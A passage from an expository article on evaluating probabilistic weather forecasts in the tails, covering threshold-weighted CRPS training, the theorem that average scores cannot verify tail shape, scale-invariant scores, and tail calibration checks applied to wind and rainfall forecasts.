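where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble. Training chooses eight numbers, namely a, b, c, d and four for the seasons. The ensemble was the UK Met Office's, with 18 members and a lead time of 48 hours. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months.

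Training on the twCRPS instead of the CRPS improved the twCRPS in the test period by an average of 0.8% for a threshold at the 80th percentile and 1.3% for the 90th. In the best of four groups of stations, the gains were about 1.4% and 2.5%. With the 90th percentile as the threshold, the ordinary CRPS worsened by a larger percentage, 3.64% for the cut-off normal distribution and 2.85% for a similar logistic one. The gains and losses are percentages of different quantities, since the twCRPS is only a small part of the CRPS, but larger gains in the tail consistently came with larger losses elsewhere.

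This *body-tail trade-off* arises because the same eight numbers must fit both calm and stormy days. In a simulation, Wessel and colleagues drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one, and tried to recover the centre of the first and the tail shape of the second. The CRPS identified the centre well but not the tail shape, and the twCRPS did the reverse.

Training on the twCRPS also needs a lot of data. The training period at a single station contains only about 64 days above the 90th percentile, and Wessel and colleagues found little benefit from training on stations individually. They got consistent gains only by pooling many stations, and they needed more stations for the 90th percentile than for the 80th. Even then, the advantage shrank near the 99th percentile, whichever threshold they used for training.

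### Limiting the loss on ordinary days

One remedy is to minimise both scores together:

CRPS + γ · twCRPS.

This is itself a twCRPS, with a weight of 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it. It is also strictly proper, so it avoids the problem that many different models may fit equally well under a 0/1 weight. With γ = 20, the model with the cut-off normal distribution kept nearly all the gain in twCRPS, while its loss in CRPS fell from 3.64% to 1.58%.

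Another is to train two models separately and average their distribution functions, a method known as a *linear pool*:

F = λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₂,

where F₁ comes from training on the CRPS and F₂ from training on the twCRPS. With λ = 0.6, Wessel and colleagues kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss.

Some algebra shows why this works so well. The CRPS and twCRPS are both integrals of squared errors, so for either score S with weight w,

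S(F, y) = λS(F₁, y) + (1 − λ)S(F₂, y) − λ(1 − λ) ∫ (F₁(z) − F₂(z))² w(z) dz.

The last term is never positive, so on every day the pool scores at least as well as the weighted average of the two models' scores. With λ = 0.6, it gets at least 40% of the gain in twCRPS and at most 40% of the loss in CRPS. The more the two models disagree, the better the pool does relative to these limits. Changing λ also requires no retraining, unlike changing γ.

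Weights on quantiles instead of thresholds suit users who lose more from errors in one direction. Suppose a wind farm operator must promise an amount of power, and each missing unit costs three times as much as each surplus unit. The operator should promise the 25% quantile of the forecast, and so needs a model that is accurate around that level. Van den Bergh and Smet (2026), in *Tailored postprocessing of ensemble forecasts with distributional regression networks*, describe training neural networks on a quantile-weighted CRPS for such users. Their weight function has two adjustable parameters and gives an exact formula for the score for some distributions, including the logistic. They apply the method to wind power in Belgium's offshore zone, but their conference abstract gives no figures for the gain.

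### More flexible models

A more flexible model might escape the trade-off, since it can describe the body and the tail separately. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same UK stations with forecasts three days ahead. It compared EMOS with two kinds of neural network. Like EMOS, a *distributional regression network* outputs a cut-off normal distribution, but it can learn more complicated links between the ensemble and the wind. A *conditional generative model* outputs random samples, so its forecast can take any shape.

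They set the threshold at 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile, and tried adding either the twCRPS or a penalty for *tail miscalibration* to the CRPS in the loss function. Tail miscalibration measures whether winds above the threshold occur as often, and are as strong, as the forecasts imply. The table shows the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone when each addition is multiplied by 5 in the loss function. Negative numbers mean the forecasts became worse.

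| Model | Addition to the loss | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | twCRPS | −0.09 | 0.12 | −13.55 | 44.81 |
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −4.77 | −1.16 | −187.19 | 65.36 |
| Regression network | twCRPS | −0.11 | 0.28 | 10.17 | 48.90 |
| Regression network | Tail penalty | −0.12 | −0.73 | −15.83 | 2.33 |
| Generative model | twCRPS | −0.15 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 49.28 |
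| Generative model | Tail penalty | −0.98 | −2.03 | −42.35 | 56.88 |

Adding the twCRPS to the training loss improved the twCRPS by less than 0.5% in every model, while the statistical correction in the Swiss study improved the ordinary CRPS by about 15%. A service that still uses raw ensembles will therefore gain far more from correcting them than from weighting the loss used in the correction.

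Tail calibration improved much more, by 45% to 49%, while the CRPS worsened by at most 0.15%. The tail penalty gave better tail calibration for two of the three models, but it worsened the twCRPS for all three. The 187% deterioration for EMOS is relative to a small initial error, and the gain in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Even so, adding the twCRPS seems safer.

Using flexible models was not enough to ensure calibrated forecasts in the tail. Wessel and colleagues trained each neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 versions of each network had almost the same CRPS, but some regression networks were well calibrated in the tail and others were badly miscalibrated. All 100 generative models were miscalibrated there. A developer therefore can't tell from a single network's CRPS alone whether it is well calibrated in the tail. Both additions to the loss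 reduced the variation in tail calibration between versions.

The tail penalty has to cover how often strong winds occur and how strong they are. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in the strength of winds above the threshold, the networks moved so much probability above it that they predicted strong winds far too often. Conditional scores also don't penalise errors in how often winds exceed the threshold.

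Training the generative model also required the fair versions of the scores. The computation needed for a sample-based CRPS grows with the square of the number of samples, so Wessel and colleagues reduced the number from 250 to 50 for the last stage of training. They used the fair formulas to avoid bias from the smaller samples. These formulas can fail to constrain a lone member, which can make such training unstable, but this caused no problems here.

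A wind of 12.5 m/s is a strong breeze that rarely does damage. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher thresholds but had too few observations above them.

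## What an average score cannot show about tails

With more observations, Wessel and colleagues could have studied stronger winds, but no average score can show that a forecast's tail is correct at arbitrarily high wind speeds. For any proper score, weighted or not, some forecasts with the wrong kind of tail have almost the same expected score as the true distribution.

### A theorem about every proper score

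In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove the claim in their title using two definitions. Distributions F and G are *tail equivalent* if they have the same upper limit, possibly infinite, and the ratio of F's exceedance probability to G's approaches a finite positive number as the threshold rises towards that limit. F has a *heavier tail* than G if this ratio grows without bound, or if F has a higher upper limit than G.

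Take a proper score and a set of distributions that includes all mixtures of its members, and assume that all expected scores are finite. Let G be the true distribution. If the set contains a distribution with a heavier tail than G, then for every ε > 0 it also contains a forecast that is not tail equivalent to G but has an expected score within ε of G's.

The proof builds that forecast as a mixture, F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G, where F has the heavier tail. However small λ is, F dominates the mixture far enough out. Let L(F, G) be the expected penalty for stating F when outcomes follow G. An outcome from F_λ comes from F with probability λ and from G otherwise, so

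(1 − λ) L(F_λ, G) = L(F_λ, F_λ) − λ L(F_λ, F).

Because the score is proper, L(F_λ, F_λ) is at most L(G, F_λ), and L(F_λ, F) is at least L(F, F). Substituting both and rearranging gives

L(F_λ, G) − L(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × ( L(G, F) − L(F, F) ).

The bracket on the right does not depend on λ, so the whole bound shrinks to zero with λ.

Suppose daily rainfall exceeds 50 mm with probability 1%, and the excess follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm. A rival forecast matches this distribution up to 50 mm but moves 1% of the probability above 50 mm to a Pareto tail, in which the excess is greater than x mm with probability (1 + x/10)^(−2).

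| Daily rainfall above | Truth | Rival forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| 100 mm | once in 41 years | once in 39 years |
| 150 mm | once in 6,000 years | once in 2,100 years |
| 250 mm | once in 130 million years | once in 12,000 years |

With a weight of 1 above 50 mm, the true distribution has an expected twCRPS of about 0.1 mm, and the rival's is less than three billionths of a millimetre higher. Their logarithmic scores differ by at most 0.0001 per day, because the rival's density is never less than 99% of the true density.

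This mixture may look contrived, but standard models show a milder version of the problem. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, give a formula for the expected CRPS when the truth and the forecast both follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*. This is the usual model for excesses over a high threshold, with

P(excess > x) = (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

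The *extreme value index* γ describes the kind of tail. A positive γ gives a power-law tail, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative γ gives a tail with an upper limit. Suppose the true distribution has γ = 0.25 and scale σ = 1, and a forecast has γ = 0.275 and σ = 1.1. The forecast's expected CRPS is only 0.5% worse than that of the true distribution. But it puts the level exceeded once in 10,000 cases at 46 instead of 36, and the level exceeded once in a million cases at 175 instead of 122.

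Taillardat and colleagues had already proved the weighted CRPS case. They kept the true distribution up to a high threshold u and replaced the tail above it. The expected excess loss contains the square of the probability of exceeding u, so it approaches zero as u rises if the replacement tail has a finite mean.

The second part of Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem covers what they call *max-functionals*. A max-functional is a summary figure whose value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values. The tail index γ is one example, and the highest possible outcome is another. If some forecast in the set has a larger value of the figure than the truth does, then for any ε > 0, some forecast has that same larger value and an expected score within ε of the truth's. In the rainfall example, the true index is 0, but every mixture with the Pareto tail has an index of 0.5.

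Asking forecasters for the index itself doesn't help, because no score makes the honest index the only optimal answer. Suppose one did, and consider mixtures of two distributions with indices of 0.1 and 0.5. As the share of the second distribution rises from zero to one, the expected score difference between answering 0.1 and answering 0.5 changes linearly and switches sign, so the two answers tie at some mixture. But that mixture has an index of 0.5, so 0.5 should have been strictly better. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, the index can't be calculated from any finite list of figures for which such a score exists. The variance, by contrast, can be calculated from two such figures, the mean and the mean of the square.

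### Combining several scores

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows why using many scores at once would not help to rank forecasts, even though a forecast that does well on one score might do badly on another. Suppose the true distribution is G, and a collection of proper scores guarantees that every forecast with a heavier tail than G has an excess loss of at least some fixed amount on one of them. Then, for each such forecast H, the excess loss from forecasting G when H is true has no upper bound across the collection. For the CRPS and other kernel scores, the excess loss stays the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped, so the excess loss of every heavier-tailed forecast would also have no upper bound when G is true.

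For example, an evaluator could divide the Brier score at every threshold by the squared true exceedance probability and take the largest excess loss. At high enough thresholds, a forecast with a heavier tail than the true distribution overstates the exceedance probability by an arbitrarily large factor, so its largest excess loss is infinite. This holds whether the tail is slightly or far too heavy, so the measure cannot show which of two such forecasts is better.

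### How much the theorem matters in practice

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to ordinary statistics. Mixing in a tiny share of a very spread-out distribution can give a forecast an arbitrarily large variance while hardly changing its expected score, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. They add that most users want to predict something like next year's highest rainfall or the size of excesses over a threshold, rather than the extreme value index. Brehmer and Strokorb partly agree, noting that the index is often only a tool for estimating a high quantile or an expected loss in the tail, and that scores can assess forecasts of those quantities better.

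Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also point out that no method can detect a component of the distribution that the data are unlikely to contain. In the rainfall example, even if the rival forecast were correct, only one day in 10,000, or about one every 27 years, would come from the Pareto tail.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of scores, since no other method could overcome the shortage of data either, but the problem still matters. If flood damage grows with the square of the excess rainfall, the expected damage is finite under the true distribution and infinite under the rival, even though their scores are almost equal. An insurer should therefore not take a good average score as evidence about losses far larger than any on record. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper on pretrained models for data in tables, lists among its limitations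 that similar expected scores need not mean similar tails.

### Studying the distribution of the scores

Taillardat and colleagues propose looking at the whole distribution of daily CRPS values instead of their average. They test the idea on simulated days, each with a rate Δ drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1. Each day's outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/Δ. Over many days, the outcomes follow a generalized Pareto distribution with index 0.25. The table shows some of the average scores over a million days.

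| Forecaster | Forecast | CRPS relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Exponential with the day's true mean | 100% |
| Half-informed | Equal mixture of ideal and climatological | 103.6% |
| Extremist, 1.4 | Exponential with a mean 40% too high | 106.7% |
| Climatological | The same generalized Pareto every day | 114.3% |
| Extremist, 1.8 | Exponential with a mean 80% too high | 122.9% |

Taillardat and colleagues object that the second extremist ranks below the climatological forecaster even though it has the right kind of tail, with an index of zero. But a tail with the right index can still give inaccurate probabilities. On a day with Δ = 1, the extremist overstates the probability of exceeding five times the mean by a factor of 9, and the climatological forecaster by a factor of 6. At ten times the mean, the factors are 85 and 147, so which forecaster has the better tail depends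 on the threshold.

Their alternative relies on the fact that, when the outcome y is far above most of the forecast distribution, the CRPS is close to y − c, where c depends only on the forecast. A climatological forecaster has the same c every day, so the scores on extreme days have the same kind of tail as the outcomes. An informed forecaster has a larger c on days when an extreme is more likely, which changes the distribution of the scores.

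The evaluator fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the outcomes above a threshold, collects the forecaster's CRPS values on those days, and measures how far their distribution is from the fitted one. The measure is the Cramér-von Mises statistic Ω, which adds up squared differences between the two distribution functions. The index is

T = 1 − Ω(climatology) / Ω(forecaster).

The index is zero for climatology and rises towards 1 as the forecaster's scores differ more from the climatological pattern. In the simulation, it ranked the calibrated forecasters by how much they knew about Δ, and the order was stable as the threshold rose from the median to the 99.995th percentile. But the extremists scored higher than the ideal forecaster.

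That failure occurs because the index uses only days with extreme outcomes, which is the selection that causes the forecaster's dilemma, and because it measures distance from climatology rather than closeness to the truth. Taillardat and colleagues therefore restrict it to forecasts that have passed a calibration check. They support the ranking with simulations and leave the theory to later work.

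A simpler version of the idea is to shuffle the forecasts among the days and compare the scores before and after. If shuffling makes no difference, the forecasts contain no information about particular days. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues used this method to look for a climate trend in annual rainfall maxima from the north-eastern United States. Their model used temperature to predict how often extreme rain occurs, and shuffling the temperatures made its scores worse, which suggests the trend is real.

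### When uncertain places dominate the average

Averages of the CRPS also give more weight to errors where outcomes are larger in scale, a problem that arises well within the range of the data. If the outcome is exponential with mean b and the forecast overstates the mean by 50%, the expected excess CRPS is 0.05b. The same relative error therefore adds four times as much to the expected score at a station with a mean of 20 mm as at one with a mean of 5 mm. Days with widely spread forecasts likewise dominate an average over time.

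Scoring errors by their absolute size suits some users, for example if each extra millimetre of rain does the same damage everywhere. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because drains and dams are built for local conditions. They start from *local scale invariance*, a property introduced by Bolin and Wallin. A score has this property if small errors in a forecast's location and spread, measured relative to the true spread, worsen the expected score equally whatever that spread is. The logarithmic score has it, but the CRPS does not. *Local tail-scale invariance* is a weaker version that requires this only of distributions conditional on exceeding a threshold, for all sufficiently high thresholds.

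The twCRPS lacks even the weaker property, so Ólafsdóttir and colleagues propose the *scaled weighted CRPS*. Written as a loss, with v the chaining function, it is

E|v(X) − v(y)| / E|v(X) − v(X′)| + ½ log E|v(X) − v(X′)|.

To see that it is proper, let D be the forecast's value of E|v(X) − v(X′)| and D₀ the true distribution's value. Because the twCRPS is proper, the expected distance between forecast and outcome is at least (D + D₀)/2. The expected score is therefore at least

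½ + D₀/(2D) + ½ log D,

which is lowest at D = D₀. An honest forecast reaches that minimum.

The next table shows the expected excess loss when a forecast overstates the mean of an exponential distribution by 50% and the threshold is the station's own 90th percentile.

| True mean at the station | twCRPS | Scaled weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.070 mm | 0.244 |
| 20 mm | 0.279 mm | 0.244 |

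With one fixed threshold for all stations, the probability of exceeding it would still depend on the local spread, which the weaker property ignores.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues compared the twCRPS with the scaled score on simulated water levels based on the Great Lakes. Annual maxima vary more than twice as much on Lake Michigan-Huron as on Lake Superior. They tested two models, the first of which overstated the spread by 50% on Superior only, and the second on Michigan-Huron only. The twCRPS strongly favoured the first model. The scaled score favoured each about half the time, except at high thresholds, where the lakes' different tail shapes affected the result.

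In the rainfall study, the two scores disagreed at the highest threshold reported, each station's 99th percentile. A model with its extreme value index fixed at zero ranked narrowly first on the twCRPS, scoring 0.01018 against about 0.0102 for three more flexible models. On the scaled score it was far behind them, at 1.53 against about −0.9. This is probably because the scaled score divides by the forecast's own spread above the threshold, so a forecast with too light a tail receives a large penalty when an extreme occurs. But at very high thresholds, only the censored likelihood score, which also has local tail-scale invariance, still showed significant differences between models.

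The division also leaves the score undefined for an ensemble with no member above the threshold, because the spread above the threshold is then zero. The ordinary twCRPS is still defined in that case.

### Checking calibration above a threshold

Scores compare forecasters, while calibration checks test whether outcomes occur as often as a forecast implies. The usual check computes the *probability integral transform*, or PIT, which is the forecast's distribution function F evaluated at the outcome y. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values F(y) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

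Keeping only the PIT values from extreme days would be a mistake. The sober forecaster gives winds above 20 m/s a probability of 1%, so every such wind has a PIT value above 0.99, even if the forecast is perfect. In their review of verification tools, Allen and colleagues instead use the conditional value

(F(y) − F(r)) / (1 − F(r))

for each outcome above the threshold r. For the sober forecaster, a wind of 25 m/s gives 0.63. If the forecast is right about the size of the excesses, the histogram of these values is flat. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tail is too light, and too many near 0 mean that it is too heavy.

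Like conditional scores, these histograms do not assess the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold. Allen and colleagues therefore add a reliability diagram, which compares forecast exceedance probabilities with observed frequencies. For ensembles, they advise using the conditional check only if about ten or more members are likely to exceed the threshold.

The Swiss temperature forecasts show why the extra check is useful. The statistically corrected forecasts looked well calibrated overall, but above 25 °C and 27 °C they overstated both how often heat occurred and how severe it was. The raw ensemble overstated both even more.

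Allen, Koh and colleagues turn the two checks into a definition of *tail calibration*. The first part, occurrence, compares the number of outcomes above a threshold t with the number the forecasts implied:

(number of days with y > t) / (sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t).

This ratio should approach 1 as t rises. The second part, severity, requires the conditional PIT values above t to become evenly spread. A single plot can show both parts. For each u between 0 and 1, the evaluator counts the days above t with a conditional PIT value of at most u and divides by the same sum of stated probabilities. The result should be close to u.

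A forecast can pass on severity and fail on occurrence, or the reverse. If the sober forecaster is right, the alarmist passes on severity but has an occurrence ratio of 0.05. Another forecaster might issue the right set of exponential forecasts but assign them to days at random. That forecaster passes on occurrence, because the stated probabilities are right on average, but fails on severity, because the largest outcomes tend to fall on days with forecasts of small ones.

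Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. Suppose outcomes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a forecaster picks at random between two forecasts, one uniform from −1 to 1 and the other uniform from 0 to 2. The PIT histogram is flat, but the forecaster gives values above 0.99 an average probability of 25.5%, when the true probability is 1%.

### Rainfall forecasts for central Europe

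Allen, Koh and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in 2017 and 2018. They compared ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, a smoothed version of it, and two statistically corrected versions. One correction used a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which allows a heavier tail. Both were cut off at zero and trained on the CRPS.

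The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the GEV version's, but its tail was much too light above 5, 10 and 15 mm. The GEV version's plots looked well calibrated both overall and in the tail. A weather service that chose by the CRPS alone would have picked the version that was less reliable for heavy rain, though it might have chosen differently using a twCRPS for heavy rain.

The formal tests are less favourable to the GEV version than the plots are. Its p-values for severity were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 at the three thresholds, and those for occurrence were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. The tests treat all forecasts as independent, although one storm can bring rain to many stations, so some of the small p-values may exaggerate the evidence against the GEV version. The other three versions had p-values near zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. The highest threshold, 15 mm in a day, is only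 about the 99.5th percentile, far below the rainfall that causes most floods.

### Ranking forecasts that are both calibrated

Calibration checks cannot replace scores, because an uninformative forecast can pass them. In the simulation by Taillardat and colleagues, the ideal and climatological forecasters are both tail calibrated, but only the ideal one can warn of a dangerous day. A twCRPS at a finite threshold correctly gives the ideal forecaster the better score.

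Allen, Koh and colleagues suggest a stricter check that could separate such forecasters. They sort the days into three groups by the value of Δ and check tail calibration within each group. The ideal forecaster passes in every group and the climatological one fails. With real data, the evaluator would group days by something known in advance, such as the season or the weather pattern. Allen, Koh and colleagues concede that the check gives no ranking if the forecasts are miscalibrated, or if each forecaster has information the other lacks.

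Tail calibration is also defined in the limit as the threshold rises, but an evaluator can check it only at thresholds that some outcomes exceed. In the example with the Pareto tail, the rival's expected occurrence ratio at 100 mm is 0.97, and rain that heavy falls about once in 41 years, so no realistic record would contain enough such events to detect the error. Beyond the range of the record, forecasters have to assume how the tail continues, usually by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest outcomes they have.
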